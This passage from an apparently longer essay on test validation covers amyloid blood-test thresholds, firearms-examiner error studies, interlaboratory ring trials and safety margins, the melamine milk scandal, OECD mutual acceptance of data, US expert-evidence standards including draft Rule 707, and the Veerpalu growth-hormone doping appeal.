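*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes the interpretation and use of a test score as a chain of inferences. In a mathematics exam, an examiner goes from a student's answers to a score, then to how the student would do on other questions of the same kind, then to how well the student can use mathematics outside the exam, and finally to what the school should do. Each inference needs its own evidence. If a school uses the exam to assign weak students to a remedial class, it needs evidence that such students learn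 more there than they would elsewhere. That evidence wouldn't justify using the same exam to refuse someone a diploma.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) objects that this makes validity far too broad. It defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature even if the doctor prescribes the wrong drug. This definition is simpler, and it prevents a foolish policy from counting against a sound test. But someone making a decision, such as a regulator, also has to check what can be inferred from the measurement, whether or not that counts as validity. The dye in the skin test may have measured cell survival perfectly well in all 65 agrochemical formulations, but inferring irritation from cell survival still failed.

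### Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease

Doctors can look for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, with a brain scan or a spinal fluid test. Scans are expensive and spinal taps are unpleasant, so a blood test would be welcome. The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 clinical practice guideline on blood-based biomarkers, by Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, sets different requirements for two uses of such a test. The guideline applies to patients with cognitive impairment who are seeing a specialist.

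For triage, a blood test for amyloid needs at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A negative result makes amyloid unlikely, and a positive one leads to a scan or spinal-fluid test. To replace those tests, a blood test needs at least 90% on both measures. According to the guideline, many commercial tests don't reach these levels.

The table shows what a patient would learn from a test that just meets each requirement, if amyloid is present in half or a fifth of the people tested.

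| Use of the test | Share with amyloid | Chance of amyloid after a positive result | Chance of no amyloid after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (90% sensitivity, 75% specificity) | 50% | 78% | 88% |
| Triage | 20% | 47% | 97% |
| Replacement (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Replacement | 20% | 69% | 97% |

A test must have the same sensitivity whether it is used for triage or alone, because a patient who tests negative may have no further test in either case. It must have higher specificity when used alone, because there is no second test to correct a false positive, as there can be in triage. A patient without amyloid may then receive an amyloid-clearing drug, which can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

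Positive results under the replacement standard are much less reliable in the lower rows. If a fifth of patients have amyloid, almost a third of positive results are wrong. This matters for family doctors, who see more patients with other causes of memory trouble than specialists do. In *Acceptable Performance of Blood Biomarker Tests of Amyloid Pathology*, Schindler, Galasko and colleagues (2024) recommended at least 85% specificity for triage in primary care, but accepted 75% in specialist clinics if follow-up tests were available. At 85% specificity, only 60% of positive results would be right in a group where a fifth of patients have amyloid.

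A correct positive blood test shows that a patient has amyloid, but many older people have amyloid without any symptoms. Jansen, Ossenkoppele and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence of Cerebral Amyloid Pathology in Persons Without Dementia*, estimated that its prevalence among people with normal cognition rises from 10% at age 50 to 44% at age 90. Even if a blood test always agreed with the reference standard of scans and spinal fluid, the doctor would still have to judge whether amyloid explains the patient's memory loss. In Kane's terms, the evidence covers the step from the blood result to amyloid, but the diagnosis needs another step.

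Some tests also give indeterminate results. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a blood test for amyloid after a study of 499 patients. Up to a fifth of them got an indeterminate result. Among the rest, 92% of positives and 97% of negatives matched the scan or spinal-fluid test. Leaving out the hardest cases makes a test look more accurate, but this does little harm if those patients then have a scan. The FDA said doctors should not use the test for screening or as a stand-alone diagnosis.

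### Matching bullets to guns

Unclear results cause more trouble in forensic firearms comparison. An examiner compares marks on two bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope and decides whether the same gun fired both. The possible answers are identification, elimination and inconclusive. Unlike the skin test, the protocol has no numerical cut-off, so much of the method depends on the examiner's judgement.

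The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It required more than one study, by independent groups, before it would call a method that depends on judgement valid. In these studies, examiners compare items of known origin and researchers count the mistakes.

Fingerprint comparison had two suitable studies and passed PCAST's review, although the studies' results differed widely. The upper 95% bound on the rate of false identifications was 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the other. If PCAST had relied on the first study alone, the upper bound it reported would have been 17 times lower than the second study's.

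Firearms comparison had only one suitable study and did not meet the standard for scientific validation. In many of the other studies, examiners received a set of bullets and a set of guns, and every bullet matched one of the guns. They could work out some answers by elimination, which isn't possible when the gun that fired the bullet may not be in the set.

*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) is the study that PCAST accepted. Its 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly eliminated 1,421, wrongly identified 22 as coming from the same gun, and called 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and got an error rate of 1.5%, or 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. The rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 35% if they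 count as errors.

Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so the errors were not independent. The average error rate of 1 in 66 is too high for most of these examiners and far too low for a few, and a court can infer little from it about a particular witness.

Researchers have since done more of the testing PCAST asked for. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Accuracy of Comparison Decisions by Forensic Firearms Examiners*, gave 173 examiners deliberately difficult items. When the items came from different guns, the examiners made false identifications in 0.7% of bullet comparisons and 0.9% of cartridge-case comparisons. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Forensic Cartridge-Case Comparisons*, tested 228 examiners. When inconclusive answers were excluded, the examiners were right more than 99% of the time for both same-gun and different-gun pairs.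 When those answers were included, they correctly identified 93% of same-gun pairs but eliminated only 64% of different-gun pairs.

PCAST's demand for a second study has arguably been met, and the debate is now about what an inconclusive answer means. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science*, argued that an inconclusive answer can be an error if the marks contain enough information for a decision. Examiners can reply that some marks are too poor to support a decision, and that admitting this is good practice. Both points are reasonable, but the studies let examiners avoid difficult comparisons without penalty. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" in a study but "identification" in a similar criminal case would have a higher error rate in court than any of these studies found. Volunteers who know they are being tested may well be more cautious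 than usual.

The US Department of Justice rejected PCAST's approach in 2021, arguing that studies of this design are not the only way to validate a forensic method. Courts are divided, and many still admit the testimony. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The majority thought the research could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun, but not a claim that no other gun had fired the bullets.

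## Agreement between laboratories

A laboratory that repeats a test on the same material and gets nearly the same result every time has shown good repeatability, but the result may still be wrong. If the laboratory's balance reads 5% too heavy in every run, the runs will agree with one another. A second laboratory with its own balance would probably get a different result, which is why regulators also ask for reproducibility.

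### The parts of a result

Chemists usually describe these errors with the model in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of a standard known as ISO 5725. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) In this model,

result = true value + method bias + laboratory bias + random error.

Method bias is the error that comes from the method itself. ISO measures it as the difference between the average result of all laboratories and an accepted reference value. Laboratory bias is the difference between one laboratory's long-run average and the average of all laboratories. ISO calls this the "laboratory component of bias", because it uses "laboratory bias" for a laboratory's total difference from the reference value. Random error is the variation between runs when the same person repeats the test on the same equipment within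 a short time.

Statisticians measure scatter by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Laboratory bias and random error vary independently, so their variances add:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance.

Method bias doesn't appear in this second equation. It shifts every laboratory's results by the same amount, so it causes no disagreement.

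### A legal limit of 50

Suppose the law allows at most 50 units of a contaminant in a food. Repeated results from one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the biases of different laboratories have a standard deviation of 3 units. Assume for now that the method itself has no bias. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.16 units.

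Suppose laboratory bias has a variance of 9 and random error has a variance of 1 per run. Averaging ten runs from the same laboratory reduces the random error but not the bias, so the variance is 9 + 1/10 and the standard deviation is 3.02. More runs in that laboratory can't bring the standard deviation below 3. Averaging one run from each of ten laboratories reduces both the bias and the random error, so the variance is (9 + 1)/10 and the standard deviation is 1.0.

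A regulator who relies on a single result has to leave a safety margin below the limit. Suppose the regulator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a food whose true level is exactly 50. A normally distributed result falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time, so

margin = 1.645 × 3.16 = 5.2.

The regulator should clear the food only if the result is below 44.8. Foods further over the limit will pass less than 5% of the time. If the regulator accepts only a 1 in 1,000 chance of clearing a food that is over the limit, the multiplier is 3.09 and the result must be below 40.2.

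The margin's drawback is that it stops some legal food. The table shows how often this happens when a food's true level is 46.

| Testing plan | Standard deviation | Clear the food only below | Chance of stopping a food at 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in one laboratory | 3.16 | 44.8 | 65% |
| Ten runs in one laboratory | 3.02 | 45.0 | 63% |
| One run in each of two laboratories | 2.24 | 46.3 | 44% |
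| One run in each of ten laboratories | 1.00 | 48.4 | 1% |

A laboratory that knows only how much its own runs vary would set the margin at 1.6 and clear anything below 48.4. It would expect a food exactly at the limit to pass at most 5% of the time, but the food would pass 30% of the time.

If a result above the limit leads to punishment, the margin should go above the limit instead of below it. A prosecutor who relies on one result and accepts the same 5% risk should act only if that result is at least 55.2.

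### How a trial works

The regulator can learn the between-laboratory figure only from a ring trial, which chemists call a collaborative study.

The organiser first recruits laboratories, ideally at random from all those that will use the method. Volunteers who helped to develop the method are likely to do better than the laboratories customers later hire. *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies* (Horwitz, 1995) usually requires chemists to use at least eight laboratories with valid results on five materials. Toxicologists often use three.

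Three laboratories are very few for estimating a margin for differences between laboratories. If the averages of three laboratories have a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 19. For the same standard deviation, the interval runs from 2.0 to 6.1 with eight laboratories and from 2.2 to 4.7 with fifteen. A trial in three laboratories can reveal that a method fails outside its developer's laboratory, but a regulator can't determine from it how large the margin should be.

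The organiser then mixes each material until it is uniform, divides it into portions and sends them out under code numbers. If the material is uneven, differences between portions will look like differences between laboratories. The codes keep technicians from recognising a repeat sample and adjusting the second result to match the first. In ISO's basic design, every laboratory tests the same materials the same number of times.

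A statistician estimates the repeatability variance from the repeated runs within each laboratory. The statistician then calculates the variance of the laboratories' averages and subtracts the part that random error explains, which gives the between-laboratory variance. In the food example, if each laboratory did two runs, the averages would have a variance of about 9.5. Random error accounts for 0.5 of this, which leaves 9.

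Some data will look suspicious. Cochran's test identifies a laboratory whose repeats are far more scattered than those of the other laboratories, and Grubbs' test identifies one whose average is far from the rest. The statistician usually flags but keeps a value that chance would produce between 1% and 5% of the time, and discards one that chance would produce less than 1% of the time unless there is a good reason to keep it.

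Discarding one laboratory's results can change the verdict on a method. Suppose nine laboratories report averages around 50, with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth reports 60. Including the tenth raises the standard deviation to 3.3. The lower figure is better if the tenth laboratory mixed up its samples, but the higher one is better if it followed the protocol correctly with a different brand of equipment, because a customer could send a sample to a laboratory like that one. The organiser therefore needs to choose the outlier rule before seeing the data. Horwitz's protocol also limits removals to two-ninths of the laboratories.

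The organiser should also set the pass mark in advance. Trials of skin and eye tests that sort chemicals into positive and negative have commonly required 85% agreement between runs in one laboratory and 80% between laboratories. ISO 5725 doesn't cover such yes-or-no results, and percentages of agreement can be misleading because they depend on the samples chosen. If laboratories in the food example reported only whether a sample was over 50, two laboratories would almost always agree about a food at 40, but only 72% of the time about a food at 47 and half the time about one at 50. A mediocre method could therefore pass the trial if the organiser chose clear-cut samples.

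A lopsided set of samples can also inflate agreement. Two laboratories that each called 90% of chemicals harmless at random would agree on 82% of them, enough to meet the 80% mark without testing anything. Recording the underlying measurements helps because they show how much the laboratories differ. Regulators can also use them to recalculate the agreement if they later move the cut-off.

### A trial with trout gill cells

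The fish gill test, which the OECD adopted five years after the experiments ended, had gone through a trial of this kind. It estimates how poisonous a chemical is to fish without using live fish. A technician exposes rainbow trout gill cells to increasing concentrations of the chemical and uses three fluorescent dyes to find the concentration that halves the cells' viability.

Fischer, Belanger and colleagues (2019) reported the trial in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of the RTgill-W1 Cell Line Assay for Predicting Fish Acute Toxicity*. The lead laboratory and five laboratories new to these cells each tested six chemicals three times. All six laboratories met quality criteria that the organisers had set in advance. The standard deviation averaged 15.5% of the mean within a laboratory and 30.8% between laboratories.

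If the 30.8% describes single runs, the between-laboratory part from the variance equation is √(30.8² − 15.5²), or about 27%. Differences between laboratories then account for three-quarters of the variance, so extra runs in one laboratory would have helped little. If the 30.8% describes laboratory averages, the between-laboratory share is slightly higher.

Whether 30.8% is good enough depends on the decision. The six chemicals differed in toxicity by a factor of about 10,000, so laboratories would rarely disagree about which of two such chemicals was more toxic. But they could easily disagree about the hazard class of a chemical near the boundary between two classes. Results for six chemicals also can't establish whether the test predicts the deaths of real fish. The evidence for that comes from a separate comparison covering more than 70 chemicals. The OECD published a validation report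 on the test to support its guideline.

### Checking the laboratory

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, as in a ring trial, but to evaluate the laboratories rather than a method. The laboratories may use different methods, and organisers repeat the exercise regularly because staff and equipment change. ISO covers proficiency testing in a separate standard, ISO 13528.

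The organiser assigns the material a value and gives each laboratory a z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the assigned value, divided by a chosen standard deviation. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value is 50 and the chosen standard deviation is 3, a laboratory that reports 60 has a z-score of 3.3 and needs to find out what went wrong.

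Someone relying on a single result needs both a ring trial, which shows how laboratories perform on the whole, and proficiency testing of the laboratory that handles the sample, since that laboratory may be unusually bad. WADA, for example, requires anti-doping laboratories to undergo proficiency testing for accreditation. A laboratory may take more care with a sample it knows is a test, so organisers learn more if they can disguise the sample as ordinary work.

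A laboratory can also fail a proficiency test for reporting the right answer, because organisers often use the participants' average as the assigned value. Suppose the true value is 50, but nearly all participants use a method that reads 10 too low. The assigned value will be about 40, and a laboratory that correctly reports 50 will get a z-score of 3.3 and fail.

### When every laboratory makes the same mistake

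Agreement between laboratories doesn't show whether a method is biased, and if it is, adding laboratories can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose the method in the food example gives results that are 4 too low in every laboratory, and a food has an illegal true level of 52. The food has a 16% chance of passing with a single result and a cut-off of 44.8, but a 64% chance with ten laboratories and a cut-off of 48.4. With a hundred laboratories it is almost certain to pass, because the margin shrinks with the scatter while the bias stays the same.

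Some Chinese milk suppliers exploited a weakness of this kind in a scandal exposed in 2008. Laboratories commonly estimated the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, because nearly all the nitrogen in ordinary milk is in protein or varies closely with the amount of protein. The suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. Under the usual conversion for milk, a gram of melamine counts as more than 4 grams of protein. Any competent laboratory using the nitrogen method would have reported the same inflated figure. According to the Chinese government, about 300,000 infants fell ill and six died.

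A trial can estimate a method's bias only if the organiser has another way to know the right answer. ISO accepts a reference value from scientific theory, from the experimental work of a national or international organisation, or from a consensus of collaborating laboratories. If none of these is available, the organiser may use the average of a specified set of measurements. A consensus or an average does little to reveal the method's bias if all the laboratories behind it used that method, because the reference value will then contain the same bias.

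Even a perfect reference value is useful only for checking results on similar samples. A certified sample of ordinary milk wouldn't have exposed the melamine problem, because the nitrogen method works well on ordinary milk. The laboratories needed a sample with melamine in it, or a second method that measured protein directly.

### Agreement under ideal conditions

Organisers can also improve agreement by tightening the protocol. They might require one supplier for the cells and one model of instrument, or send out finely ground powder when customers will send whole grain. In the food example, this might reduce the between-laboratory standard deviation from 3 to 1. A single result would then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the margin would shrink from 5.2 to 2.3.

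This is a real improvement if later users of the method work under the same conditions. If the type of plastic dish affects the results, the protocol ought to specify the dish. But if laboratories go back to their usual suppliers and grind their own samples, the old standard deviation of 3 may return. With a margin of 2.3, a food exactly at the limit would then pass 23% of the time instead of 5%.

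Before a trial between laboratories, developers can deliberately vary the conditions that users are likely to change, such as the temperature or the age of a reagent, to see whether the results change. Chemists call this ruggedness testing. If a method gives similar results under all these conditions, it needs fewer restrictions, and regulators can be more confident that laboratories that agree in the trial will also agree in routine work. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a model with one shared harness or several.

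### Who pays for the trial

A ring trial mostly benefits people who didn't pay for it, because once a method becomes an official guideline, competitors of the company that developed it can use it too. The OECD notes that small companies need investors' money to validate their methods.

In December 2022, the OECD's national coordinators discussed how to encourage laboratories to take part in validation. They also considered methods that rely on costly new technology and are hard to transfer. According to the OECD's record, some coordinators were open to judging such methods case by case, while others thought guideline methods should always be transferable so that other laboratories could verify the data. Always requiring transferability is safer for a stand-alone test, but somebody has to pay for the transfer.

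The following month, the coordinators publicly called for "urgent mobilisation of national and regional resources" to show that methods from single laboratories are reproducible and reliable. The OECD announced the appeal, which its Chemicals and Biotechnology Committee supported. The coordinators said a lack of money for such studies was holding back methods that could replace animal tests, according to *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*, a web page from NICEATM, the US government centre that evaluates these methods.

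The OECD then surveyed people who work on validation and received 121 responses. Gourmelon (2023), in *OECD Stakeholders' Survey and Workshop on Operational and Financial Aspects of Validation*, reported that a validation study costs roughly €200,000 to €500,000, excluding staff time. The main expenses were training new laboratories, running the test in several of them, and buying, coding and shipping the chemicals. Some respondents suggested saving money by using fewer chemicals and laboratories, but that would make the estimate of reproducibility less certain.

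A large majority of respondents thought that everyone with an interest in validation should help fund it, rather than method developers paying alone. Public money would also reduce a conflict of interest, because a developer who pays for a trial has a reason to choose friendly laboratories and easy samples. Countries organise validation differently. Gourmelon (2023) noted that a national centre coordinates most validation studies in Japan, while ICCVAM doesn't coordinate them in the United States. In the European Union, a network of laboratories contributes to validation, but funding can be a problem.

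The OECD held a workshop on these questions in December 2023. Its *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* (2024) again noted the need for more public funding, including for independent peer review, so the original appeal had evidently not solved the problem. It also recommended making existing expertise better known to developers. In June 2026, the US National Institutes of Health announced a new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application, with NICEATM as one of its divisions. NICEATM doesn't describe the office as a response to the OECD's call.

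## Acceptance by a governing body

Even if a manufacturer has a validated test and matching results from eight laboratories, officials in another country can ignore them until a body with authority over those officials accepts the test.

Acceptance gives everyone the same rule. Two manufacturers whose chemicals both leave 48% of skin cells alive get the same label, even if one employs a toxicologist who could argue for a cut-off of 45%. Acceptance also makes the committee that approved a method answerable for it, because anyone harmed by a bad method knows whom to press to withdraw it. It saves time because nobody has to defend the biology of the skin test again for every new chemical. It also lets governments agree to use results from each other's laboratories.

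But acceptance changes what people may do with a result without making the method more accurate. The artificial-skin test missed 14 of 25 irritant farm chemicals, and a committee vote would not have changed that number.

### Experts, courts, regulators and contracts

Experts accept a method gradually, by using it and no longer arguing about it. They don't usually vote, so it can be hard to say when acceptance happened or who is responsible for it.

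A court accepts a method only for the case before it. An American judge who admits a test result has decided only that the jury may hear it, and a judge in another state may refuse the same kind of evidence. A regulator's acceptance applies to everyone in its jurisdiction and comes before any dispute begins.

The parties to a contract can also agree that a particular test will settle a question between them. In *Toepfer v Continental Grain* (1974), a buyer had agreed that an official inspector's certificate would be final on the quality of a cargo of wheat. The inspector got the grade wrong, but the English Court of Appeal held the buyer to the certificate because the parties had chosen a quick answer over the right to argue about it later.

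A method can have only some kinds of acceptance. American security agencies use lie detectors to screen their staff, but most American courts exclude the results. WADA also excludes them in a comment on its 2027 Code.

### Mutual acceptance of data

The OECD runs a system that lets a company test a chemical once and use the data in many countries. Under a decision its members adopted in 1981, a government must accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. These principles cover how a laboratory plans a study, records it and stores the raw data. The United States had written similar rules in the 1970s, after investigators found that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had been inventing results.

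No government can inspect every foreign laboratory, so each inspects the laboratories on its own territory and relies on other governments to inspect theirs. Some countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, India and South Africa, have joined on the same terms. A Japanese company can therefore run the skin test once and send the report to regulators in Washington, Brussels and Brasília. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry more than €300 million a year. It also spares the animals that laboratories would otherwise use in repeat studies.

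Governments in the system have to accept each other's data, but each can draw its own conclusions and decide which tests to require and how to act on the results. A skin-test report that is enough by itself to clear a chemical in one country may not be enough in a country that uses the optional class for mild irritants, because the test can't tell a mild irritant from a harmless chemical.

Good laboratory practice is also narrower than its name suggests. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory carried out the study it planned and kept honest records, but the study may still have been a poor way to answer the question.

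### Frye and Daubert

American courts have argued for a century about how much weight to give a method's acceptance by experts. The argument began with *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning to testify that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused to allow the testimony, and the appeals court agreed because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists.

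This standard is fairly easy to apply, since a judge only has to find out what the experts think. But a sound new method can't meet it until enough of them have heard of the method. The answer can also depend on whom the judge asks. If the relevant field consists of people who make their living from a technique, they will probably accept it.

The Supreme Court replaced the standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families believed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of human studies that had originally found no link. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists had not published or generally accepted that kind of reanalysis. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence,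 in force since 1975, had displaced *Frye*. A judge should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The appeals court then applied the new standard and excluded the families' evidence again, so they still lost.

Suppose one laboratory method is a year old, and a good ring trial measured its error rate at 1%. Practitioners have used another method for fifty years without ever measuring its errors. A judge who applies *Frye* strictly would exclude the new method and admit the old one. Under *Daubert*, the judge has good reason to admit the new method and ask hard questions about the old one.

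Judges have more to evaluate under *Daubert*, but few have scientific training, and the Supreme Court set no maximum error rate. A judge who can't follow the statistics may still rely on general acceptance. Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use *Frye*. Maryland gave up its version in 2020. In *Abruquah*, its highest court applied the new standard and limited testimony about matching bullets.

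### Rule 702 and evidence from machines

Judges did not always apply Rule 702 as its drafters intended. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many judges treated the rule's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh after hearing the expert. A 2023 amendment therefore put the standard of proof into the text. The party offering an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

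"More likely than not" is a low bar for a test that may decide a case alone. A judge who thinks a method is 60% likely to be reliable can let the jury hear the result, but the jury still has to decide whether it is enough to convict. If an unreliable method's results are worthless, a jury with no other evidence and no further reason to trust the method couldn't reasonably convict on the result.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a computer's output when no expert presents it. Furman gives the example of a facial-recognition match offered by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The other side can't cross-examine the software and would learn nothing useful by questioning the operator.

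Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The draft would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought that term was too broad. A few saw no problem yet that needed a rule, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

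Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted as evidence without an expert to explain it. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could show a system was reliable. In May 2026 the committee postponed a decision and favored a narrower draft limited to AI. Under this draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert, but a judge could accept other proof of reliability in "exceptional circumstances". The party offering the output would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

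The new draft is not in force. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

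A validation study with known faces can show how often the software matches the wrong person, and an expert can say whether the photograph in the case is too dark or blurred for those error rates to apply. A judge needs both if the match is the main evidence against a defendant.

### The three conditions in the anti-doping rules

Anti-doping officials have written all three conditions into the World Anti-Doping Code. The 2027 version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Until then the 2021 version applies, and its provisions on proof are the same in substance.

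Under the article on sufficient proof, the B sample usually provides confirmation, but a laboratory can instead split one sample in two and use the second part to confirm the result. For most banned substances, WADA treats any reported quantity as a violation. The main exceptions are substances with a decision limit, a level that a reading must exceed before it counts against the athlete.

Anti-doping panels must presume that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been through peer review. An athlete who wants to dispute that presumption must first notify WADA, which has ten days from receiving the notice and the case file to join the proceedings or offer evidence. If the case reaches the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the final court of appeal for most international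 sport, WADA can have the panel appoint a scientific expert. Some decisions cannot be challenged at all, including which substances WADA bans.

The rules rely on accreditation for laboratory work. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) sets the requirements that apply from January 2027. If an athlete shows a departure from the standard that could have caused the finding, the anti-doping organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that it did not, which is a higher standard of proof than the athlete has to meet. Most mistakes outside the laboratory, such as a failure to educate athletes properly, are not a defence.

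Athletes accept these terms as a condition of taking part, so the system is based on contract as well as regulation. They consent less freely than the wheat buyer did, because an athlete who refuses the terms can't compete elsewhere.

### Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier and Olympic champion, gave a blood sample in January 2011 that tested positive for human growth hormone. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In its March 2013 award, *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, the panel accepted the test method but rejected its cut-off.

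Growth hormone is hard to test for because the body makes its own, releasing it in about ten pulses a day. The level in the blood can vary 500-fold between a pulse and a quiet period. Laboratories therefore measure a ratio between the hormone's molecular forms. Natural growth hormone contains several forms in fairly steady proportions, while the injected drug contains only one, so an injection raises that form's share. Two kits with different antibodies measure the ratio, and all four readings, from both kits on both samples, must exceed the limits.

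| | Decision limit | Veerpalu's A sample | Veerpalu's B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

The first dispute was over who had to prove that the test was valid. The federation argued that its laboratory in Cologne was accredited, so the panel should presume validity. The panel disagreed. Accreditation, which doesn't include a check of decision limits, supports a presumption that a laboratory did its work properly, but the federation had to prove that the method itself was sound.

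The panel then found that the federation had proved the method reliable. Its developers had described how it worked in a peer-reviewed paper. Veerpalu complained that these scientists also made the kits and appeared as expert witnesses, and that WADA had refused to give his experts the kits or the underlying data. The panel accepted WADA's explanation that releasing the kits would help dopers beat the test, and it thought the scientists unlikely to risk their reputations. ICCVAM's rules for toxicology are stricter on this point, calling for disinterested reviewers with access to all the data.

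WADA wanted decision limits with 99.99% specificity, or at most one false alarm for every 10,000 clean athletes. Its first study produced different limits for two ethnic groups, and WADA used the higher ones, which came from 45 men of African origin for one kit and 48 for the other. By the 3/n rule, finding no reading above a limit in 45 clean men establishes only that the false-alarm rate is below about 7%.

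WADA's statisticians fitted a curve to the readings and calculated the limit that only 1 in 10,000 clean athletes would exceed. They used a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, so the limit was 3.72 standard deviations above the average logarithm. But they estimated the standard deviation from only 45 people, and the true value could easily be 26% higher, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The limit would then be only 2.95 standard deviations above the average, and about 1 clean athlete in 600 would exceed it. Even this calculation assumes that the lognormal curve is correct, and 45 readings are too few to check its far end.

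The federation pointed to two later studies that had supported the limits. They were larger, but the second kit still had few readings.

| Study | Men measured with kit 1 | Men measured with kit 2 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, group that set the limits | 45 | 48 | Lognormal |
| First check, combined with data from the first study | 801 | 142 | Gamma |
| Second check | 1,297 | 352 | Gamma |

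The change of curve weakened the federation's case the most. WADA's experts had told the panel that they used the lognormal curve, and the federation mentioned the gamma curve only after a second round of written questions. It explained that the lognormal curve didn't fit the later data. The panel accepted this, but thought the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from those data. The panel also couldn't tell which samples WADA had left out as suspicious, or why. High readings from dopers should be left out, but leaving out high readings from clean athletes with unusual blood makes the limit too low. As far as the panel could tell, no outside scientist had reviewed the calculation.

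The federation had some good arguments. WADA had chosen the more cautious of two curves that fitted the first study, and an athlete had to exceed the limits on both kits. The second kit adds less protection than it seems to, because an athlete with an unusually high natural ratio may exceed both limits. The test's record in use was more persuasive. More than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positives, and the federation considered at least eight of them genuine, since four athletes had confessed, one had medical permission to take the hormone and three had not contested the result. Even if all 12 had been false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have been at most 12 in 10,000. This upper bound is low, but too high to confirm the rate of 1 in 10,000 that WADA claimed.

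The panel lifted the ban, but it stressed that the limits might be correct and that the federation just hadn't proved they were. In its statement, quoted in CTV News' *Olympic ski champion Andrus Veerpalu wins appeal on doping ban*, the court even noted "many factors" suggesting that Veerpalu had taken the hormone. FasterSkier, a website that covers the sport, concluded that nobody could now use the same limits to prosecute other athletes. WADA recalculated the limits, and in 2014 the court banned a Finnish skier, Juha Lallukka, based on the same test.

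The rules have since moved in WADA's favour. In 2011 the federation's rules contained a presumption about laboratories but none about methods, and WADA added the presumption of scientific validity in its 2015 Code. Suppose a panel thinks it 65% likely that a decision limit is sound, and that comfortable satisfaction requires about 80%, although WADA gives no figure. The athlete would win under the approach in *Veerpalu* but lose under the present Code, which requires athletes to show that the limit is probably wrong. Athletes could still argue that WADA never consulted the relevant scientists, but if WADA did consult them, the lack of peer review that troubled the *Veerpalu* panel would no longer defeat the presumption.

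### For and against deference

The presumption has a sensible purpose. Veerpalu's case took more than two years and involved witnesses from both sides and two rounds of written questions about statistics. If every athlete could make a federation prove the chemistry from the beginning, small federations would stop bringing cases, and three arbitrators with legal training would often get the science wrong.

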